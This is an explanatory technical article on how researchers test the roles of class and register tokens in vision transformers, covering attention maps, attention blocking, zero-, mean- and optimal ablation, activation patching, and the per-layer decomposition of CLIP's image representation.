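# Ablation, masking and patching experiments on class and register tokens in vision transformers

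## What are class tokens and register tokens?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that represents an image as a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and updates them together through a stack of layers. Most tokens represent small squares of the image, but class and register tokens start as learned vectors with no image content. The class token (CLS) ends as the model's summary of the whole image. Register tokens, which some newer models add, give the network extra working space. Researchers can guess what these extra tokens do from pictures of the network's attention. They test those guesses by blocking a token from receiving information, overwriting its state or copying in its state from another image, and then measuring how the output changes.

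### From image to tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took the transformer, a design from machine translation, and applied it to images with as few changes as they could. Their model cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into squares of $P \times P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. For an image 224 pixels on a side and patches of 16 pixels, $N$ is 196. A learned linear map $\mathbf{E}$ turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of $D$ numbers, the patch token. The class token, a design inherited from the language model BERT, goes in front of the patch tokens and brings the sequence to 197. To every token the model then adds a position embedding, a learned vector for that place in the sequence, because without it the network would treat the image as an unordered bag of patches:

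$$\mathbf{z}_0^{cls} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{class}} + \mathbf{e}_0, \qquad \mathbf{z}_0^{i} = \mathbf{E}\,\mathbf{p}_i + \mathbf{e}_i \quad \text{for each patch } i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_{\text{class}}$ is the learned class vector, $\mathbf{p}_i$ holds the pixels of patch $i$, and $\mathbf{e}_0$ and $\mathbf{e}_i$ are the position embeddings. These vectors form the starting sequence $\mathbf{z}_0$.

Each of the $L$ layers then changes the sequence in two steps:

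$$\mathbf{z}'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})) + \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}$$

$$\mathbf{z}_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_\ell)) + \mathbf{z}'_\ell$$

MSA (multi-head self-attention) is the only step in which tokens exchange information. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately, using the same weights. LN (layer normalization) rescales each token's vector before each step. Both equations end by adding the old state back in, so each layer adds to a token's state rather than replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream.

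Model names give the size and the patch width. ViT-B/16 is the "Base" model, with 12 layers and $D = 768$, and uses patches 16 pixels wide. "Large" has 24 layers and $D = 1024$, and "Huge" has 32 layers and $D = 1280$.

### How the class token takes in the image

Inside one attention head, three learned linear maps give every token a query, a key and a value. The head compares the class token's query $\mathbf{q}$ with the key $\mathbf{k}_i$ of each token $i$ and turns the scores into weights:

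$$a_i = \text{softmax}_i\left(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i/\sqrt{D_h}\right)$$

Here $D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head's output for the class token is the average of the value vectors under these weights:

$$\mathbf{o}_{cls} = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i$$

The sum runs over all tokens, including the class token itself and any registers. A layer runs several heads side by side (12 in ViT-B, 16 in ViT-L) and projects their outputs back to $D$ dimensions. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write the result as a double sum, over heads $h$ and tokens $i$, leaving out the normalization for simplicity:

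$$[\text{MSA}^\ell]_{cls} = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} \alpha_i^{\ell,h}\, W_{VO}^{\ell,h}\, \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}^{i}$$

The matrix $W_{VO}$ combines the value map with the output projection. Each term is one token's contribution through one head, calculated by multiplying a transformed copy of that token's current state by a weight.

The class token begins with the same numbers whatever the image, since $\mathbf{x}_{\text{class}}$ and its position embedding are both parameters fixed at the end of training. In the first layer its query is therefore the same for every image too, and only the keys and values of the patches vary. Adding up everything the layers write into the class token gives

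$$\mathbf{z}_L^{cls} = \mathbf{z}_0^{cls} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}[\text{MSA}^\ell]_{cls} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}[\text{MLP}^\ell]_{cls}$$

The first term is a constant. The MLP terms can only transform what the class token already holds, because the MLP has no access to other tokens. All information about the image must therefore reach the class token through attention. If the class token could not attend to any other token in any layer, its final state would be the same for every image. This follows from the architecture, but experiments are needed to find which layers and source tokens matter in a trained model, and how much.

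The same layers process class and patch tokens, but training makes their states different. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, measured the cosine similarity between the class token and the patch tokens, averaged over 1,000 images and all layers of a DINOv2 model (described below). The normalization just before attention reduced this similarity to about zero, while patch tokens stayed similar to one another. This appears to happen because a few coordinates are large in one kind of token and almost absent in the other, and a normalization with a separate learned scale for each coordinate can use them to separate the two kinds. Overwriting a class token's state with a patch token's, or the reverse, would therefore probably give the later layers an input unlike anything in training.

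A ViT does not need a class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried averaging the final patch tokens and classifying the average. This performed very poorly at first, but they traced the whole gap to the learning rate, and with a suitable one the two designs worked about equally well. If a model does have a class token, though, training adapts the rest of the computation to it.

### Where the prediction comes from

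In a supervised ViT, which learns from labelled images, a classifier takes the normalized final state of the class token and returns a score for each category. The classifier is a small MLP during pre-training and a single linear layer after fine-tuning. It doesn't use the final states of the patch tokens. Patch tokens affect the prediction only through the information the class token takes from them through attention, so the last layer's changes to the patch tokens have no effect on the prediction. DeiT-III, a later training recipe for supervised ViTs, is the most common example in work on registers.

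CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from images paired with captions. A linear projection maps the class token's final state into the same space as the output of a text encoder, and training raises the cosine similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. To classify an image without further training ("zero-shot"), a user encodes a sentence such as "An image of a Chihuahua" for each category and picks the sentence most similar to the image. Gandelsman and colleagues used OpenCLIP, an open reproduction trained on LAION-2B image-text pairs. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object categories, their three models had zero-shot accuracies of 70.22% (ViT-B/16), 75.25% (ViT-L/14) and 77.95% (ViT-H/14).

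In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) used no labels or captions. They trained a student network to match a teacher network whose weights are a moving average of the student's earlier weights. One loss compares the two networks' class tokens on different crops of the same image. A second loss compares the student's tokens at patches hidden from it with the teacher's tokens at the same positions. This gives patch tokens their own training objective, which they lack in CLIP and in most supervised models. Since the network produces no category scores, researchers freeze it and train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on the frozen states. On ImageNet, the probe reached 81.1% accuracy for the smallest DINOv2 model and 86.5% for the largest, which has 1.1 billion parameters. CLIP's ViT-L/14 reached 84.3% under the same protocol.

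The input to such a probe differs between papers. *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data* (2023) uses only the class token of the final layer, and notes that the DINOv2 protocol also includes joining it to the average of the patch tokens and using several layers. When an experiment damages the class token, a probe that also receives the patch average can lose less accuracy because it has a second source of information.

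In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach up to 6.7 billion parameters and then distilled the result into smaller models. During training, they tracked image classification with a linear classifier on the class token, and segmentation (labelling every part of an image) with a linear layer on the patch tokens. Classification accuracy rose throughout, but segmentation performance began to decline after roughly 200,000 training steps, while the patch tokens were growing more similar to the class token. In response, they added a loss that keeps the similarities between patches close to those of an earlier checkpoint.

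### Artifact tokens and registers

In many large ViTs, some patch tokens have unusually high norms (vector lengths). Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, plotted the norm of every output patch token in the largest DINOv2 model. Most norms lay between 0 and 100, but 2.37% of the tokens exceeded 150. These high-norm artifact tokens become distinguishable around layer 15 of 40. They occur mostly in uniform background, where a patch looks like its neighbours, and receive a large share of the class token's attention. Among DINOv2 models, only those of size Large and above had them. OpenCLIP and DeiT-III also had them at size Base, whereas the original DINO (2021) did not. Darcet and colleagues proposed that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image, and several intervention experiments have since tested this interpretation.

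Darcet and colleagues proposed register tokens as a remedy for high-norm patch tokens. A register token is an extra learned vector that, like the class token, joins the sequence after the patch embedding and doesn't correspond to any part of the image. It passes through every layer, other tokens can attend to it, and the model discards it at the output. Because it starts the same for every image, any information it holds about a particular image must have reached it through attention. Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III with and without registers, and the high-norm patch tokens disappeared from every model trained with registers. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts, but they chose to use four, as does DINOv3.

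| Model family | Training signal | Usual source of the prediction | Registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT, DeiT-III | Category labels | Classifier on the class token | None; experimental versions with four |
| CLIP, OpenCLIP | Captions | Similarity of the projected class token to text | None; experimental versions with four |
| DINOv2 | Images only | Linear probe, on the class token with or without patch tokens | None at first; later versions with four |
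| DINOv3 | Images only | Linear probe on the class token | Four |

### Attention maps and the inference from them

A class-token attention map shows the weights $a_i$ that the class token places on the patches, drawn over the image at each patch's position, with brighter areas for higher weights. Most maps show one head of the last layer, or an average over its heads. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used attention rollout, which averages the heads in each layer and multiplies the resulting matrices across all layers, to account for mixing among the patches in earlier layers. They concluded from the maps that the model attends to regions relevant for classification.

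The original DINO made such maps popular. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) describe the class token's role as "to aggregate information from the entire sequence" and report that their model's last-layer heads traced the outlines of objects. To measure this, they kept the highest-weighted patches that together held 60% of the attention and compared that mask with hand-drawn object outlines in the PASCAL VOC 2012 dataset. They scored the match by Jaccard similarity, which is the area the two masks share divided by the area they jointly cover. A small DINO model with 16-pixel patches scored 45.9, a supervised model of the same shape scored 27.3 and a random baseline scored 22.0. *Teaching Matters* (2022) repeated the comparison for every layer and more training methods. The late-layer maps of supervised and CLIP models matched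 objects much worse than those of self-supervised models, but the gap was smaller in early and middle layers. Maps made from the average attention of the patch tokens did about as well as those from the class token, so a good outline does not specifically show what the class token gathers.

People commonly infer from a clear attention map that the output relies on the patches with high weight. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call the idea behind this the patch integration assumption, which holds that the global representation is a weighted average of local patch features and that the attention weights show which patches went into it. The formula for $\mathbf{o}_{cls}$ gives the inference a real basis, but the overlap scores do not test it because they compare the map with the object and ignore the prediction. The supervised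 model in the DINO comparison classified ImageNet images slightly better than DINO with a linear probe (79.8% against 77.0%), although its maps hardly beat the random baseline. The scores are equally consistent with the model relying on background, which would make the map accurate, and with it relying on the object, which would make the map misleading.

The equations show several ways a patch's attention weight can differ from how much the model relies on that patch. A token's contribution is its weight times its value vector, but the map shows only the weight. Suppose one patch has weight 0.6 and a value that raises the score for "dog" by 0.1 per unit of weight, while another has weight 0.1 and a value that raises it by 2 per unit. The first adds 0.06 to the score and the second adds 0.2, yet the first is six times brighter on the map. After many rounds of exchange with other tokens, a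 token in the last layer may also hold little information about the part of the image at its position; the artifact tokens are an extreme case. Rollout accounts for the exchange but still ignores the values and the MLPs.

A last-layer map also leaves out everything the class token took in earlier, which the residual stream carries forward. In a model with registers it usually leaves out the register share too, although, as Lappe and Giese point out, the attention output is then a sum of two parts:

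$$\mathbf{o}_{cls} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i\mathbf{v}_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j\mathbf{v}_j$$

If the second part dominates, a clean map over the patches can describe a minor ingredient of the result. (The class token's attention to itself, which their formula omits, would be a third part.)

Even an attention map that showed each patch's exact contribution would not establish that the output relies on a given patch. Reliance means that the output would differ if the patch's information were missing. Two patches on the same ear may both contribute heavily, yet the prediction may stay the same if either one is removed, because the other supplies the same evidence. An attention map records a single run of the unmodified model, so testing for reliance requires a second run with a state changed or a connection cut.

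## What does each way of blocking, ablating or patching a token test?

The experimenter's change to the second run limits what the result can mean. Overwriting a token's state also requires choosing a replacement vector, which cutting a connection does not. If $\mathbf{z}_\ell^t(x)$ is the state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$ on image $x$, overwriting replaces it with a vector $\mathbf{v}$, and the model recomputes everything that depends on that state. The effect is the difference between the outputs of the two runs.

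Most vision papers measure that difference by accuracy, which changes only when the correct class becomes or stops being the top prediction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that such a measure can miss a component whose effect is real but too small to change the top prediction. They prefer to measure the difference between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one. So unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence that an intervention had no effect than an unchanged score is.

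### Cutting attention

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, stopped one token from reading another by adding minus infinity to the score between them before the softmax, in every head of a layer. With $s_i = \mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i/\sqrt{D_h}$, the weights become

$$a'_i = \frac{\exp(s_i + m_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j + m_j)}, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if token } i \text{ is blocked}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

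Setting a token's attention score to minus infinity before the softmax gives the token zero weight, because the exponential of minus infinity is zero. The softmax then divides the full weight among the remaining tokens in their old proportions. An experimenter can instead set the unwanted weights to zero after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged, so they sum to less than one. Authors use "zeroing attention" for both methods, and only the formula or code shows which one they ran.

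Suppose the class token gives a weight of 0.4 to each of two patches and 0.2 to a register. Per unit of weight, the patches' values raise the score for "dog" by 2 and 1, and the register's value raises it by 4. The register's average value over a dataset would raise it by 3.5.

| Intervention | Attention output | "Dog" score |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.4\mathbf{v}_1 + 0.4\mathbf{v}_2 + 0.2\mathbf{v}_r$ | 2.0 |
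| Weight zeroed after the softmax | $0.4\mathbf{v}_1 + 0.4\mathbf{v}_2$ | 1.2 |
| Attention blocked before the softmax | $0.5\mathbf{v}_1 + 0.5\mathbf{v}_2$ | 1.5 |
| Mean value at the register, weight kept | $0.4\mathbf{v}_1 + 0.4\mathbf{v}_2 + 0.2\bar{\mathbf{v}}_r$ | 1.9 |

The same register appears to be worth 0.8, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on the method. Zeroing its weight after the softmax subtracts its entire contribution of 0.8. Blocking it also removes the 0.8 but scales up the patches' weights by a quarter, which adds back 0.3 and leaves a net change of 0.5. Substituting the mean value removes only the 0.1 specific to this image, because the other 0.7 is also present on the average image.

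For any set of blocked tokens with total weight $A$, let $\bar{\mathbf{o}}_B$ be the weighted average of their values and $\bar{\mathbf{o}}_R$ the weighted average of the remaining ones. Zeroing after the softmax changes the output by $-A\,\bar{\mathbf{o}}_B$. Blocking changes it by

$$\mathbf{o}' - \mathbf{o} = A\,(\bar{\mathbf{o}}_R - \bar{\mathbf{o}}_B)$$

Blocking is thus equivalent to giving the blocked tokens the average value of the others, and it measures how far their values depart from that average. Its advantage is that the output stays a weighted average, as in training, whereas zeroing after the softmax shrinks it. But if a head puts 0.9 of its weight on registers, blocking them multiplies its patch weights by ten, and a change in the output may come from the patches' larger contribution.

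An experimenter can block attention in one direction, so that the class token cannot attend to the patches but the patches can still attend to the class token, or the reverse. Blocking cuts only the direct route in the chosen layers. If the class token cannot attend to a patch in layer 8, it may still get that patch's content from a register that attended to the patch in layer 7. For this reason, Geva and colleagues blocked windows of neighbouring layers, nine at a time in the 48-layer GPT-2 and five in the 28-layer GPT-J. Blocking attention from the last word to the subject of the sentence in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) gives the same reason, leakage across positions, for blocking two layers together. If no other token can attend to a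 given token in any layer, the other tokens' states are the same as if that token had been deleted from the sequence.

### Overwriting a state

The methods of overwriting differ in the replacement vector:

| Intervention | Replacement for $\mathbf{z}_\ell^t(x)$ | What a drop in performance can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | $\mathbf{0}$ | The model needs image content, a constant part of the state, or just a state of a familiar kind |
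| Mean-ablation | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[\mathbf{z}_\ell^t(x')]$ | It needs the variation between images, or the mean is itself unfamiliar |
| Matched noise | A draw from $\mathcal{N}(\boldsymbol{\mu}, \text{diag}(\boldsymbol{\sigma}^2))$ | It needs more than each coordinate's usual mean and spread |
| Shuffling | $\mathbf{z}_\ell^t(x')$ for a random image $x'$ | It needs this image's content, or the other image's content misleads it |
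| Activation patching | $\mathbf{z}_\ell^t(x^*)$ for a chosen image $x^*$ | It needs whatever differs between $x$ and $x^*$ |

In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) applied the first four of these to registers. They calculated a separate mean for each layer from 5,000 ImageNet images and matched the noise to each coordinate's mean and variance. For shuffling, they swapped register states among the images in a batch, with a new swap at every layer. Each state is real, but a register's states at successive layers come from different images, so together they don't consistently describe any one image. Matched noise is less natural because sampling each coordinate separately destroys the correlations between coordinates.

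Each of these replacements can also apply to what an attention or MLP step adds to a token's state, instead of to the state itself. Geva and colleagues, for example, set the output of the attention or MLP step at one position to zero for ten consecutive layers. The token then keeps what the residual stream already held but gains nothing new from that source. Zeroing the state itself removes everything accumulated so far, including the learned vector and position embedding the token began with.

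### Why a zeroed token is still there

It is tempting to think of zero-ablation as removing a token, but layer normalization prevents this. For a state $\mathbf{z}$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over its $D$ coordinates,

$$\text{LN}(\mathbf{z}) = \boldsymbol{\gamma} \odot \frac{\mathbf{z} - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \boldsymbol{\beta}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{0}$, the mean and variance are both zero, the fraction vanishes, and

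$$\text{LN}(\mathbf{0}) = \boldsymbol{\beta}$$

The attention step then computes a key and a value from $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ as it would from any other input:

$$\mathbf{k}_0 = \mathbf{W}_K\boldsymbol{\beta} + \mathbf{b}_K, \qquad \mathbf{v}_0 = \mathbf{W}_V\boldsymbol{\beta} + \mathbf{b}_V$$

(The offsets $\mathbf{b}_K$ and $\mathbf{b}_V$ are zero in models without them.) The class token's score for the zeroed token is $\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_0/\sqrt{D_h}$. This score is finite, and the softmax gives every finite score a positive weight, so the zeroed token still receives attention and contributes a value, which is now the same for every image. The token's attention weight may be larger or smaller than before.

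Training gives no reason to expect a sensible attention weight on a zeroed token. For an ordinary token, the fraction in the LN formula has a length very close to $\sqrt{D}$, about 27.7 in ViT-B, so ordinary tokens all lie near the surface of a sphere before the scaling by $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$. A zeroed token lies at the centre of that sphere, and the model has never had to handle a key from there. Zeroing four registers also gives them identical keys and values, even if they differed before.

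Parodi and colleagues compared attention patterns in a small DINOv3 model with and without the intervention, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was zero in the first layer, whose input they had not changed, and grew through the later layers. At the last layer it was about 0.18 with zeroed registers and 0.001 with registers replaced by mean values.

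Zeroing a token once does not keep it at zero, because the next layer adds new attention and MLP outputs to it. Parodi and colleagues therefore overwrote the token after every layer.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Activation patching can run in two directions. Take an image of a dog and an image of a cat. Copying a state from the cat run into the dog run tests whether the original state was necessary to keep the answer "dog". Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, although no random noise need be involved. Copying from the dog run into the cat run, which they call denoising, tests whether the state is sufficient to bring "dog" back. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the denoising effect on a common scale:

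$$\text{restored share} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $d$ is the score for "dog" minus the score for "cat", the clean run is the dog run, and the corrupted run is the cat run. A value of 0 means patching did nothing, and 1 means it completely restored the original difference.

Noising and denoising can give different results. If either of two patches is enough for the prediction, as with two on the same ear, noising them one at a time leaves the answer unchanged, while denoising either one restores it. If both patches are necessary, as with one on an ear and one on the snout, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one does not restore it.

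Zero-ablation, mean-ablation and shuffling are noising experiments, which test whether the model still performs well without a token's original state. Even if it does, the token may carry plenty of information. For example, a linear probe might recover the category from a register whose removal doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. To find redundancy, an experimenter has to remove several tokens together or patch a token's clean state into a corrupted run.

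Denoising can also mislead about which layer computed the answer. A state late in the network already contains what earlier layers computed for it, so restoring it can bring back the answer even if its own layer contributed nothing. For example, if patching the class token's state after layer 10 from the dog run into the cat run changes the prediction to "dog", that state was enough for the remaining layers to produce "dog", but the information may have been computed in layer 4.

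The result also depends on the pair of images. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching reveals only the states that process differences between the two inputs. Language researchers can change a single name in a sentence, but two photographs usually differ at every patch, so copying a patch token from one to the other changes many things at once. Class and register tokens are easier to match between images because they occupy the same position in every input sequence, but a randomly chosen donor image still differs in object, background, colour and viewpoint.

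### Direct and total effects, one layer and many

Overwriting a state and recomputing the later layers gives the total effect. To measure a direct effect, the experimenter changes one term in the sum that makes up the final class token and keeps the others from the original run. Gandelsman and colleagues did this in CLIP by replacing terms with their means over a dataset, and they explicitly ignored the influence of one layer on the next. An early layer can therefore have almost no direct effect even though every later layer builds on it. A register's state has no direct effect on a classifier that takes only the class token.

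Total effects can also be smaller than direct ones. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an attention head that directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right word. If removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. This is self-repair. If the drop exceeds 0.5, the later components have instead done worse because of the ablation, which the same work classes as downstream breakage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) measures the compensation by adding up the changes in direct effect over all later layers:

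$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{l\,>\,m} \left(\text{DE}^{\,l}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{DE}^{\,l}_{\text{clean}}\right)$$

where $m$ is the ablated layer and DE stands for direct effect. By Heimersheim and Nanda's account, later components made up about 0.7 of the loss, so a measured drop may show only the remaining 0.3.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute the idea that these components switch on in response to damage. They varied the signal of one or two key neurons in steps, in four language models judging true and false statements. Of the 81 downstream directions they examined, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those had been opposing the key neurons all along. On this account, ablation releases opposition that was already present in the normal run. Either way, removing a component disturbs the balance of the whole network, so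 the total effect does not measure the size of that component's contribution.

The number of altered layers matters for the same reason. If an experimenter overwrites a register only after layer 6, other tokens may already hold copies of its content, and the register can collect more in layer 7. If performance doesn't drop, the model could do without that state at that depth. Overwriting the register after every layer prevents both problems but, as Parodi and colleagues acknowledge, can't show which layers the model depends on it in. It also lets any abnormality in the replacement build up from layer to layer.

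The effects of single layers also don't simply add up. When Zhang and Nanda restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the separate effects. Restoring a window may keep corrupted information out, or its layers may do something together that none does alone, so the result applies to the window as a whole rather than to its individual layers.

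### The dispute over the replacement

Zero-ablation is simple and needs no dataset, and researchers used it widely before examining how the zero vector affects the rest of the network. The objection is that the drop in performance combines two effects, the loss of information and an input outside the training distribution. The size of the second effect is an open question for registers, since Parodi and colleagues found large drops from zeroing but changes of about 1 percentage point or less from substituting the mean or matched noise, or from shuffling.

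Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, examine the objection for words removed from a text classifier's input. They argue that people expect the result to reflect what the model learned from data, but on an input unlike any training example the prediction depends heavily on accidents such as the random starting weights. For instance, a classifier that has only ever seen single sentiment words has not learned how to respond to a blank placeholder. They find the usual version of the objection, that the cause of the changed prediction is ambiguous, too weak, because for one trained model the prediction clearly changed because the experimenter replaced the input features.

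They also tested how much the removal method matters by taking 20%, 50% or 80% of the words out of inputs to two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They compared five methods, removing the same words with each. Masking attention to the removed words and replacing them with the special mask token did the least harm. Replacing them with zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy on a sentiment dataset by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token did. This supports blocking attention over zeroing, though the experiment removed input words, not hidden states.

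They addressed this by including examples with missing words in training. This improved robustness to removal by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the difference between removal methods, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average. For someone studying an existing CLIP or DINOv2 model, though, retraining changes the model they want to understand.

Zhang and Nanda compared what happens inside a language model when strong random noise is added to a word's embedding and when the word is swapped for another plausible one. In GPT-2 small, a group of attention heads copies the right name to the end of the sentence. On clean sentences, these heads gave that name 0.58 of their attention. After a swap, the attention pattern was preserved with the names' roles reversed. After noise, the heads gave 0.26 of their attention to the right name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads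 that control this group recovered the full score difference after a swap (a restored share of 1.04) but only 0.49 of it after noise. The noise had apparently broken the mechanism as well as removing the information. This evidence, which they call tentative, counts against arbitrary perturbation in general, but less against noise matched to a register's own statistics, which is far milder.

Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend patching from real inputs in most situations. They consider mean-ablation "slightly more principled" than zero-ablation, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a reduced model had to keep more of its components to perform well with zero-ablation than with mean-ablation.

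Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the two causes more precisely. Replacing a state can delete information about the input. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that the model treats the image as a different one or faces a combination it has never met. Shuffling is open to spoofing even though every inserted state is real, because a register from a photograph of a ship sits among patches from a photograph of a dog. Li and Janson propose to use the constant that does the least harm:

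$$\mathbf{a}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{a}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\ \mathbf{z} \leftarrow \mathbf{a}),\ f(x)\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ compares the altered output with the original one. If a replacement is chosen independently of the input, whether random or fixed, its expected loss is an average of the losses from constant replacements, so it cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant. Zero-ablation, mean-ablation and shuffling therefore do at least as much damage as the optimal constant. Since all of these delete everything about the input from that component, any damage beyond the optimal constant's must come from spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small on a name-completion task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero-ablation, 33.0% of that under mean-ablation and 17.7% of that under shuffling. By this measure, even mean-ablation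 overstated importance about threefold.

A harsh replacement such as shuffling both removes the original content and adds false information. If performance does not fall, that is strong evidence that the model does not need the original content for that task. If performance does fall, a mild replacement gives better evidence that the missing content was the cause.

Mild replacements can also hide a model's dependence on a token. Suppose a register records whether a photograph was taken at night, and the dataset contains only daylight scenes. The mean register then carries the correct value, "day", for every test image, so using it in place of the original does not lower accuracy, even though the model may rely on that value when it varies. Shuffling registers among the same images would miss this dependence too. Parodi and colleagues found that accuracy changed by at most 0.1 pp whether they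 averaged 100 images or 5,000, so the mean was stable for ImageNet, but this result does not cover variation that ImageNet lacks or tasks that use different information. The optimal constant has the same limit because it also depends on a dataset and a loss.

A mean can also be an unnatural state. If one coordinate is +10 for half of all images and −10 for the other half, its mean is 0, which no image produces. The problem is probably small for a token that varies little, but a class token varies with the category, and its average over 1,000 categories may not resemble the class token for any one of them. The definition of $\mathbf{a}^*$ doesn't require the optimal constant to be close to real states either.

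Mean-ablation and zero-ablation change a neuron's value by an amount that varies from one input to the next, and neither simply removes the contrast between paired inputs. Ahmad and colleagues place each replacement on a scale where +1 is the original value, 0 is the midpoint between the pair and −1 is the value from the opposite input. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner, while the dataset mean is 5. Mean-ablation then puts the true statement at +0.5, rather than at the midpoint or the opposite value, which leaves half the signal in place. Zero-ablation puts it at −2, beyond the value for the false statement.

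### Results that follow from the design

The outcome of some ablations is certain in advance. Parodi and colleagues zeroed the class token after every layer of three small DINO models and trained linear probes on ImageNet categories. Accuracy fell from 73.2% (DINOv2), 67.3% (DINOv2 with registers) and 62.0% (DINOv3) to 0.1% in all three. Replacing the class token with the mean class token also gave 0.1%, so they concluded that its content is specific to each image.

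The experiment also overwrote the class token in the final layer, so the probe received the same vector for every test image. It could only give the same answer each time, which is right for 0.1% of images when there are 1,000 equally common categories. The score would have been the same even if the patch tokens had identified every object perfectly. The drop confirms that the probe takes its input from the class token, which was already known. The patch-token measurements under the same intervention don't have this problem, because the intervention could have either damaged those tokens or left them intact.

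Shuffling the class token between images after the last layer is just as predictable, because each image receives its donor's prediction. If the prediction depends on the class token, an experimenter must intervene early enough for later layers to restore the token, or the prediction will reveal nothing about it.

Some null results are also guaranteed. Overwriting registers or patch tokens after the last layer cannot affect a classifier that takes only the class token. Blocking patches from attending to the class token within the last layer cannot affect it either. Replacing a register before the first layer with its mean or with the same register from another image changes nothing, because each register starts as the same vector for every image.

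## Which layers of CLIP write image content directly into the class token?

A class token can take in image content only through attention, but it could do so gradually in every layer or mostly in a few. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this in three OpenCLIP models by splitting the final image representation into one term per layer and replacing chosen terms with their means. Zero-shot accuracy hardly changed until the replacements reached the last four attention layers. Because the experiment measures direct effects, it identifies the layers that write the content into the class token, but the network may have computed that content much earlier.

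### The image representation as a sum of layer terms

Let $\mathbf{P}$ be the matrix that projects the class token's final state into the space of CLIP's text encoder. A matrix product distributes over a sum. Leaving normalization aside for a moment, the image representation $M(x)$ is therefore itself a sum, with one term for each thing that went into the class token:

$$M(x) = \mathbf{P}\,\mathbf{z}_0^{cls} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathbf{P}\,[\text{MSA}^\ell]_{cls} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathbf{P}\,[\text{MLP}^\ell]_{cls}$$

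All the terms lie in the same space as the text vectors. If $\mathbf{t}$ is the text vector for "An image of a Chihuahua", the inner product of $\mathbf{t}$ with a layer's term is the amount by which that layer directly raises or lowers the Chihuahua score. The constant term $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{z}_0^{cls}$ doesn't help the model tell two images apart, though it can favour some categories over others.

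Many CLIP models normalize the class token once more before the projection, and this step is not linear. Gandelsman and colleagues rewrite it as a scaling followed by a shift:

$$\text{LN}(\mathbf{z}) = \frac{\boldsymbol{\gamma}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} \odot \mathbf{z} \;-\; \left(\frac{\mu\boldsymbol{\gamma}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} - \boldsymbol{\beta}\right)$$

The mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ depend on the whole final state, so they depend on all the terms at once. Gandelsman and colleagues take both values from the ordinary run and treat them as constants for that image. They merge the scaling into $\mathbf{P}$ and divide the shift equally among the smallest terms of the decomposition, one for each combination of token, head and layer (28,368 in ViT-B/16). The terms then add up to the model's actual output.

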